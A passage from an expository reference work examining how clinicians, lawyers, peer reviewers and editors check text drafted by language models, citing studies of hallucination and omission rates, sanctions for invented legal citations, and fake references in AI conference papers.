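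To repair the claim, the editor first finds out whether it is true, then looks for a new citation. RARR's method helps when the question leaves out the disputed detail. A search for "When did the Port Ellery lighthouse open?" is more likely than one that includes the disputed date to find the harbour authority's page, which gives 1871. The editor can then correct the date and cite that page. If no good source answers the question, the editor should remove the claim or mark it as unverified. An invented reference alone is not a reason to remove the claim, because it may still be true.

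Rao and colleagues measured only whether replacement links worked, so their experiment does not show how often the new pages supported the claims or the claims were true. The same doubt applies when lawyers ask a chatbot to fix its own citations. In the first section's formula, a new link for a false sentence does not increase r, the share of detected errors that somebody properly repairs.

### New errors and training on corrections

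Corrections can also introduce errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) measured this for reference entries written by three models with web search. At first, 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. The share rose to 78.3% after the models revised the entries using records from clibib, a program that looks up publication details. The regression rate, which measures details that got worse, was 0.8%.

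Even a rate that low can matter in a text with few errors. In an invented example, a document contains 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong. An editing program fixes 80% of the wrong statements and spoils 0.8% of the right ones. It removes 16 errors and adds about 8, so it loses about half the benefit. If fewer than about 1% of the statements were wrong, the program would add more errors than it removed. It is therefore safer to let a program edit only the statements that a checker or a person has found to be wrong.

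Developers have also used corrections as training data. Gao and colleagues describe two editing models, FRUIT and PEER, that learned from Wikipedia's edit history, and the chatbot LaMDA, which learned from human annotations to revise its answers. They found that existing editing models did not always work well on other kinds of text, so instead of training RARR on edits, they put a few worked examples in its prompt. An edit history records only the errors that somebody noticed. If editors often replaced a dead link and left a false sentence in place, a model trained on their edits would probably learn to do the same.

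## Clinicians reviewing text written by language models

Doctors and nurses now review and sign notes, letters and messages drafted by language models. They have advantages over the lay readers in earlier experiments because they know the subject and have often met the patient. Researchers have counted the errors in these drafts, planted errors to see whether doctors notice them, and recorded what doctors change before signing.

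### How often clinical drafts are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments on transcripts of the same 25 primary care consultations. In nearly all the experiments, a 2023 version of GPT-4 turned each transcript into a clinical note. Two doctors checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and looked for anything relevant that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

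| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors. The ratio is approximate because one missing fact may take up several sentences of conversation.

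The average note had about 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would leave about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹) with at least one hallucination. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found a similar proportion by counting whole documents. They randomly chose 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital and had June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models condense each doctor's note into a summary. Two trainee emergency doctors compared each summary with the note.

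| Share of 100 summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the note | 10% | 36% |
| Contains a hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Leaves out relevant information | 47% | 50% |
| Has none of these errors | 33% | 10% |

Fifteen of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations were a product of the experiment, because GPT-4 was filling gaps where the hospital had removed words from the notes to protect patients' privacy. One of these 15 was the most dangerous error in the study, a statement that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. A senior doctor rated the potential harm of GPT-4's errors at 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7. Besides the vertigo error, only two scored 4 or more, and both were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

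Both studies tested models from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rates also depended on the instructions given to the model. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. With one of their best sets of instructions, the notes contained two major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the researchers refined the instructions on the same 25 transcripts that they used for scoring, so the best results are probably better than the same instructions would achieve on new transcripts. Asgari and colleagues were affiliated with Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original instructions.

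*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, states that published hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of a spread like this can come from counting sentences in one study and documents in another, as the two studies above show.

### Doctors who sent replies with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part in a simulation. Each reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

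- The draft misspelt the name of a medicine.
- The draft gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- The draft failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five noticed the error in the reply about the child. One doctor corrected all four drafts.

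The results also show that editing a draft does not always mean checking it. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of review would have recorded those drafts as reviewed.

These doctors removed about a third of the errors, so c × d × r in the first section's formula was about 0.33. The experiment does not show which stage failed, because a doctor who sent a draft unchanged may have skimmed it or may have read it carefully and agreed with it. There was also no comparison group writing replies without drafts, so some of these doctors might have given the same outdated vaccination advice unaided.

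After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. The researchers, quoted in Medical Economics, suggested that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors may miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work when faulty drafts are rarer than the four in 18 tested here. The experiment, with 20 doctors and four errors, is too small to give a precise rate. Two of the errors required a doctor to recognise an emergency that the draft had overlooked.

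### Cardiologists who made fewer errors with a model

A randomised trial with cardiologists had a more encouraging result. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, one with AMIE and one without. Both had the test reports and the original scans and traces, and the one with AMIE could also read its assessment and question it in a chat.

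Three specialists in inherited heart disease then rated the cardiologists' assessments without knowing which ones had involved AMIE.

| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a clinically significant error | 14 of 107 (13.1%) | 26 of 107 (24.3%) |
| Leaves out important content | 19 of 107 (17.8%) | 40 of 107 (37.4%) |
| Better overall | 46.7% of cases | 32.7% of cases |

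The specialists called the remaining 20.6% of cases a tie.

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a hallucination of likely clinical significance in seven of 107 cases (6.5%). The true rate may be higher, because this figure includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that did not appear in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

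The same problem affects omissions. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed nothing in 93.5% of cases, yet the specialists found important content missing from 17.8% of the assessments written with its help. So in at least 12 cases, the final assessment had a gap even though the cardiologist thought AMIE's was complete. Either the cardiologist left out information that AMIE had included, or AMIE omitted it and the cardiologist didn't notice.

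### Why the two results differ

Biro and colleagues looked only at drafts known to be faulty, whereas the cardiology trial compared the final quality of all the cases. A model can improve average quality even if doctors miss most of its mistakes. Suppose doctors working alone make errors in 24 of 100 cases and a model makes errors in 12. If doctors adopt the model's answers and catch only a third of its errors, eight faulty cases remain instead of 24. The trial does not show how many of AMIE's errors the cardiologists removed, or how often AMIE supplied something they would have missed.

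The tasks also differed. A drafted reply to a patient is ready to send, so accepting it takes less work than changing it. The cardiologists had to complete their own assessment and had the original test data, which gave them a basis for disagreeing with AMIE. Lay readers similarly did better when they had passages from the source.

Doctors probably spent less time on each message than on each heart case. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. If that is 7% of the response time, a reply takes about five minutes. A doctor has far more to read for a patient with several heart scans and an exercise test, so asking the model a few questions adds proportionately less work.

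The cardiologists were also reminded to look for errors. After each case with AMIE, they answered questions about whether it had hallucinated or missed anything, so they expected these questions from their second such case onwards. Biro's doctors had the more ordinary task of reviewing and editing drafts. To measure the effect of the reminder, researchers could plant errors in AMIE's assessments and give the questions to only half the cardiologists.

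Access to a capable model does not guarantee better work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors given GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 either rejected its good advice or never obtained it.

### How much expertise protects

Evidence from medical imaging suggests that experience reduces automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez discusses, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They believed that an AI system was advising them, but the researchers had made up the advice, and no language model was involved. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

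| Experience | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. When the advice was correct, experience made almost no difference. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right would therefore not learn who could overrule it when it was wrong.

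*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave better protection against software errors. Nine people read 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The groups were small, and the software again was not a language model.

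Neither experiment's results apply directly to written drafts, because a scan contains the evidence the reader needs, whereas a doctor reviewing a summary has to remember the consultation or open the record. Biro's participants were practising doctors and still missed most of the errors. Training doctors about AI may not be enough either, since Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had received such training.

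### What health professionals say about their checking

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital and its affiliated university in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. They invited 315 people and analysed answers from 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries and referral letters.

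These 56 users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them (64%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient if left uncorrected.

These figures cannot be combined into a rate of missed errors. The 64% is the share of people who had ever noticed an error, not the share of documents with one. The 70.3% is self-reported, and people may misremember or overstate how carefully they work. "Line by line" could also mean either comparing the text with the patient's record or only reading it to see whether it sounded right.

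Users who reported encountering an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the 20 users who reported none. Finding an error may make people more careful. But people who check more also find more errors, so some of those 20 may have missed them. People who trusted the tools more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31), and again the survey cannot show which came first.

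Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete checking may be sensible if people concentrate on risky documents and skim routine ones. Only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI, so the hospital apparently gave little help in deciding which documents needed the most care.

### What edits reveal about AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to edit and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

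They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that posed a risk of serious harm. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. At that rate, the whole pilot would have produced about 400 drafts with such errors. The true figure could be higher, because the physicians could report only errors they noticed.

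The scribe's maker also supplied data on how much physicians changed 960 of the notes. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The median change was 9.0% of the words, and the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences that large probably reflect personal style and specialty as well as the quality of the drafts.

Edits are a poor measure of accuracy. The physicians had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, but they changed something in 85% of the notes with editing data. The two sets of notes were not the same, but the gap suggests that many edits do not correct errors. A physician may also leave a note unedited after reading it closely and finding it correct.

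*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined edits from 200 consultations. The edits most often concerned clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Only 7.2% concerned style. Clinicians also added detail for their specialty, changed how certain a diagnosis sounded, and condensed the text, so an edit to a clinical fact isn't always a correction.

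Clinicians seem to concentrate on the part of the note that most needs attention. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they edited the assessment and plan most intensively, and some used the drafts only for sections they considered more reliable. Asgari and Williams both found that hallucinations were especially common in the plan, which sets out what patients and other doctors should do next.

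These studies count errors in drafts or edits to those drafts, but do not show how many errors remained in the signed notes. To measure that, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations, as the doctors in Asgari's study compared drafts with transcripts.

### Omissions

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement. A reader can question a wrong dose, but nothing in the text shows that an allergy has been left out. Citations do not help catch omissions, because each one is attached to something the model wrote.

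*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) shows how often doctors restore missing information. In June and July 2025, 20 doctors at a Melbourne hospital used an AI scribe for 248 emergency patients. The researchers compared the transcript, the scribe's draft and the final note for each patient. The doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, about eight added for every one deleted.

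The doctors made 872 separate additions. An automated comparison found that 722 of these (83%) contained information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out of the draft. Some of the additions may reflect a preference for longer notes. The researchers did not count omissions the doctors missed.

To find an omission, a reader has to start from the record or from a clear idea of what the note should contain. Stoiacovici and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the draft with the source record, not just reading it for plausibility. A doctor who was present at the consultation can compare the draft with memory, but a colleague who receives the discharge letter a week later can't.

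Fixed headings can make some omissions visible, because a field marked "unknown" shows the doctor what to fill in. In one revision of their instructions, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, and to mark missing details as "unknown". Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. In another series of experiments, which required fixed fields throughout and refined the writing rules, they fell from 61 to none. Several instructions changed at once, so the headings may not fully explain these reductions.

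*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* combined a similar list with citations. The system looked for a fixed set of facts about patients with heart failure and linked key details to the source documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. Such a list helps only with facts that someone expected to need. One of GPT-4's emergency summaries omitted concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose, which a standard heart failure list might not include.

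### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Hospitals adopt AI scribes mainly to save time, and the savings seem to be modest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes Rotenstein and colleagues' study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. The 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per note, or 28%, after adjusting for differences among patients and among doctors. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, results vary widely and the studies are generally of low quality.

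Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated a larger saving of 7.1 hours over 248 notes, or about 1.7 minutes per note, but they calculated this from typing and reading speeds rather than by timing the doctors. Their calculation allows about 45 seconds to read each draft and no time to compare it with the transcript. The paper lists the scribe's maker, NexusMD.ai, among its authors' affiliations.

The evidence on patient messages is less favourable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the pilots in real clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly always needed to edit them, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary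 care doctors. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply.

Checking a whole note against the transcript would take more time than most scribes save. Asgari's transcripts averaged about 110 sentences. Reading one would take about 4.6 minutes if a sentence has ten words and the doctor reads 238 words a minute, the speed Akhlaghi assumed. That is almost four times the 73 seconds saved per note in the emergency department study. Doctors can therefore keep the saving only if they check most of the note from memory, which works best soon after the patient leaves. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated the draft a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

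## Checks by lawyers, peer reviewers and editors

Lawyers, researchers and editors had a duty to check sources long before language models existed. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for the cases it cites, researchers answer for their own reference lists, and publishers hire people to catch mistakes. Invented material now gets past all of them. Court orders are especially useful for understanding why, because judges question lawyers about what they did and sometimes establish who checked what.

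### The duty to verify a court filing

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Willison (2025) recalls hoping the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that hope naive.

In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards the court, to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much checking lawyers must do can vary with the tool and the task. Courts are stricter about citations. According to the National Law Review (2026), the federal appeals court that covers New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on.

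Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to certify that they have verified any AI-generated content (Mondaq, 2026). Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings. The State Bar of California has proposed that its rule on honesty towards courts include a duty to verify citations. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, describes both proposals and notes that the documented failures now include judges' own orders.

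### Why the count of court cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2023. His public database listed 116 cases in May 2025 and 1,870 on 11 August 2026. By 19 October 2026 it had 2,203, according to Demir, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the cases (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support, an error that looking up the authority's name would not expose.

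Many of these cases involve no check by a lawyer. People representing themselves were involved in 60% of the American cases, according to an analysis by the website LawDistrict reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that such people often cannot afford a commercial legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

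The database also leaves out every error that nobody caught. Charlotin states that he tracks court decisions about hallucinated material, and not the wider universe of fake citations. A case enters only if someone noticed the error, a judge wrote about it, and someone then reported the decision or found it. A rough formula, again this reference's own, separates the quantities involved:

recorded cases = F × a × e × k

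Here F is the number of filings, a is the share written with a language model, e is the share of those that contain a hallucination, and k is the share of those hallucinations that end up in the database. Only e measures how carefully people check before filing.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports Charlotin's finding that hallucinations in court filings rose eightfold in a year. This could have happened even if people had become more careful. If lawyers and litigants used language models four times as often as before, courts caught and published four times the share of errors, and e fell by half, recorded cases would still rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 0.5 = 8. But e may instead have risen, and the database cannot show which happened.

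The total also does not show that hallucinations are rare, because nobody knows how many fake citations the courts missed. Social Science Space called an earlier total of 719 cases a drop in the ocean of American litigation, which is fair as a comparison of recorded cases with all lawsuits.

### A brief that only software had checked

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, he found his cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself.

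The three rounds of software checks probably caught very few of the invented cases, perhaps because each round repeated the mistakes of the one before. If each round had caught half of the invented cases still in the brief, the first draft would have needed 112 of them to leave 14, but the finished brief cited only 60 cases in all. Using several products does not solve the problem either. In a Connecticut case that Mondaq describes, a litigant without a lawyer consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations.

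A person could have looked up all 60 cases in five hours at five minutes each, and the lawyer admitted that he could use legal research tools at a bar library. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain the brief, his reply contained another false citation. He then submitted a third document with another invented case. In February 2026, she entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. She wrote that even by his own account, the lawyer would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read.

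### Partners who reviewed the brief but not its cases

In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. The lawyer, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT to draft part of a defence brief. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, she told the court that she knew such programs could hallucinate but not that they could invent cases. She also knew that other partners would review her work before the firm filed it.

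They did review it, but the lead lawyer told the court that he did not consider reading the cited cases part of his final review. Several experienced people can therefore review a brief while c, the share of errors that anyone checks, stays at zero for its citations. Extra reviewers may even make this more likely if the drafter expects them to find the mistakes and they assume the drafter has read the sources.

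The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously", and several of its lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles about the danger of using AI without verification. Another court had also sanctioned the drafter over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations.

The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 cases was false. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where a cited case did not support the brief's point, some of which involved invented quotations or rulings. They also found hallucinations in two earlier filings. The judge treated the firm's failure to find and disclose the full extent of the errors as more serious than the original mistake. Once the firm knew of one invented case, it should have checked everything else the drafter had produced in the same way.

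### Errors that a lawyer sent back to the chatbot

In a Louisiana injury case, a law clerk read the first draft of a motion that a lawyer had written with Claude and found fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it again. Judge Jerry Edwards then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

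The clerk did the checking and detected the errors (c and d in the first section's formula), but the lawyer left the repair (r) to the program that had made them. An experiment by Demir suggests why this is risky. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several rulings it was citing. In 1,670 questions, none of the rulings was right, and the model could give that as its answer. Six generative models still chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of these questions. A model asked to correct a false citation may likewise supply another false one when no authority supports the point. The test was multiple choice and did not include searching, so its rates do not carry over to drafting.

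People also make faulty corrections. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned he had filed invented quotations attributed to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

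The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. A lawyer could look up every cited case in a legal database and still miss the invented testimony, because only the trial record shows what the witnesses said.

### When the opposing side checks

Opposing lawyers have a motive to find each other's mistakes, which gives courts a safeguard that most readers lack. Opposing lawyers exposed the invented cases in both *Flycatcher* and *Jordan*. In October 2026, Judge Failla ordered the *Flycatcher* defence lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported him. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to point out the other side's false citations.

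An opponent's motive to check a citation depends on what is in dispute. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in March 2026, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. He denied using AI and later said that he had copied the passage from another brief, which he could no longer find. The opposing lawyers missed the errors, and the judges criticised them too, though less severely. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the invented cases supported a legal standard that neither side disputed. The opposing lawyers therefore had little to gain from looking them up. Copying from older briefs also means that a lawyer who never uses a chatbot can still file citations that one made up.

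The safeguard fails if neither side checks. In a Mississippi case in 2026, lawyers for both parties submitted AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. The judge fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from her district's court for two years. She said the case showed the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel, the lawyer who represents an out-of-town legal team before a court.

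### Invented references in published research

Unlike a court filing, a research paper has no opposing side to challenge it. Its authors compile the references, and a few reviewers, usually unpaid, judge whether the work is sound. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how invented references pass through this process. They tested language models, searched published papers, and asked researchers what they check.

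The researchers asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science, and compared the titles with bibliographic databases and search results. About half of the 331,809 usable references (50.3%) had no match. The failure rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. As in the studies by Naser and Zhao, references to recent work failed most often, with a rate of 27.6% for references dated 2000 and 98.8% for those dated 2025. The researchers looked up 400 of the failed references by hand and confirmed 392 as invalid. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers reached the models through an outside service that may not have activated the full search tools.

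The models were also bad at telling valid references from invalid ones. Given 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, they classified an average of 38 correctly, fewer than the 50 or so expected from guessing.

To search published papers, Xu and colleagues collected 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their program checked 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking these up. Of the flagged references, 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, or 29%, were invalid. These included 603 "ghost citations", which nobody could trace, and 136 references with serious errors in their details.

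| | Average for 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one invalid reference | 0.89% | 1.61% |

Invalid references were already appearing in 2020, before ChatGPT, so the increase does not mean that language models caused every one in 2025. About 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 had an invalid reference, compared with about 130 if the earlier rate had continued. The excess of roughly 105 papers is a better measure of what changed than the total, although the study cannot prove that AI caused it.

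One reference that appeared in 16 papers gave the wrong title for a real paper on image recognition. The researchers traced the mistake to a button on the website OpenReview that produces a ready-made citation. Academics evidently copied references without checking them even when no language model was involved, and chatbots now produce worse references for them to copy.

The true number of invalid references could be much higher than 739. To look for missed errors, the researchers checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no invalid ones. The error rate among all accepted references could still be as high as about 0.75% (the 95% upper limit, 3/400). Across 2.2 million references, that would be about 16,000 invalid references. The program also compared only titles, so it could not detect when a real paper fails to support the claim it is cited for.

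### What researchers say they check

In the survey of researchers, most of those who used AI said they always verified its references, yet many respondents admitted to copying references without checking. Xu and colleagues interpret this apparent conflict as a sign that people overstate their diligence.

| Who answered | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | Always check a perfect-looking AI reference elsewhere | 65 of 75 (86.7%) |
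| Everyone | Have copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it | 39 of 94 (41.5%) |
| AI users | Have cited a paper suggested by AI without reading its full text | 13 of 75 (17.3%) |
| Reviewers | Check the reference list carefully | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Reviewers | Often click a reference's link to see whether the paper exists | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Reviewers | Have suspected a submission of containing fake references | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |

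The two figures can both be true, although respondents may have overstated how much they check. One concerns references that an AI tool supplies, and the other concerns entries copied from anywhere online, such as Google Scholar. The second question also asked whether people had ever done this, and of the 39 who said they had, 26 said rarely and 13 said often. A researcher might look up every reference from a chatbot and still have copied one entry from a website years ago. Measuring the difference between what respondents say and what they do would require checking their own papers.

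Only 30 reviewers answered the questions about peer review. Of these, 18 skimmed the reference list and five ignored it. When reviewers did look, they mostly wanted to know whether important related work was missing, an aim they mentioned almost three times as often as checking that the cited papers exist. A reviewer can read a whole reference list for omissions without noticing that an entry is invented.

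Nearly all respondents (91.5%) held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. That is reasonable, since authors should already have the papers they cite, but it means that a reference may go unchecked if the author citing it doesn't check it. Respondents volunteered through social media or email, so people who care about the subject were probably over-represented.

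### A hundred invented references at NeurIPS

Hallucinated references have got past peer review at NeurIPS, a leading conference on artificial intelligence. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used their company's software to scan 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. People at the company then checked the flagged references and judged 100 of them to be hallucinated. These appeared in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. GPTZero sells the software, so it has an interest in the result.

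Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of the faulty references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four carried a working identifier that led to a different paper. A reviewer who clicked such a link would see a real paper and might not compare its title with the one in the reference.

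Ansari argues that the fake references got past reviewers because each combined several kinds of deception. His evidence is weak. He reports that all 100 had more than one kind of fault, but his method required him to give every reference both a primary and a secondary category. He also categorised all the references himself and had no record of what reviewers did.

A simpler and more likely explanation for some of the examples is that nobody read the reference list for errors, which agrees with what the reviewers in the survey said. One reference named its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and included a note that the web address was still to be updated. Another credited a paper to John Smith and Jane Doe. Anyone checking the list would probably have stopped at the first of these.

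The analysis also cannot show what share of fake references reviewers catch, because it covers only papers that the conference accepted. However, the organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, state in ACL (2026) that reviewers found many non-existent references in submissions, which led the organisers to reject those papers.

Ansari found that one fake reference may have spread by a route no reviewer could have blocked. The same reference had appeared in the first version of another paper. Although that paper's authors later corrected it, Ansari suggests that a language model learned it from the uncorrected version. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from that version by hand.

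### What conferences changed in 2026

ACL took the firmest action, rejecting more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited non-existent work. Before publishing the 2026 proceedings, the organisers ran an automated check on all accepted papers, and senior committee members looked up every reference it flagged. The rejected papers had to go through the normal submission process again. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) had earlier found hallucinated references in about 300 papers from ACL and its related conferences, with a sharp rise in 2025.

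Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, hired GPTZero to check future submissions during review. According to The Decoder, both ICLR and NeurIPS treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction. NeurIPS (2026) also announced that it had rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, but it was enforcing a policy on AI-written text and does not present those rejections as a check on references.

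Researchers disagree about whether one fake reference should disqualify a paper. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let their authors correct them, and what a fake reference reveals about the rest of the work. The case for rejection is that authors cannot have read an invented source, which gives reason to doubt their other claims. A severe penalty may also make people check their references. The case for correction is that an experiment can be sound even if the paper's introduction contains a bad reference.

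Authors correcting a paper in a hurry may replace a fake citation with a real paper that does not support the sentence. A conference that allows corrections should therefore ask authors to identify the passage in the cited paper that supports the claim. Rejection prevents a hurried correction only until the authors submit the paper elsewhere.

### A book that went to a fact-checker

Book publishers traditionally leave most fact-checking to the author. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about how artificial intelligence affects truth, had more safeguards than many books. Rosenbaum used chatbots for research, marked in his notes which information came from them, and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Five days after the book came out on 12 May 2026, *The New York Times* asked him about several quotations, and he confirmed the next evening that they were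 AI hallucinations.

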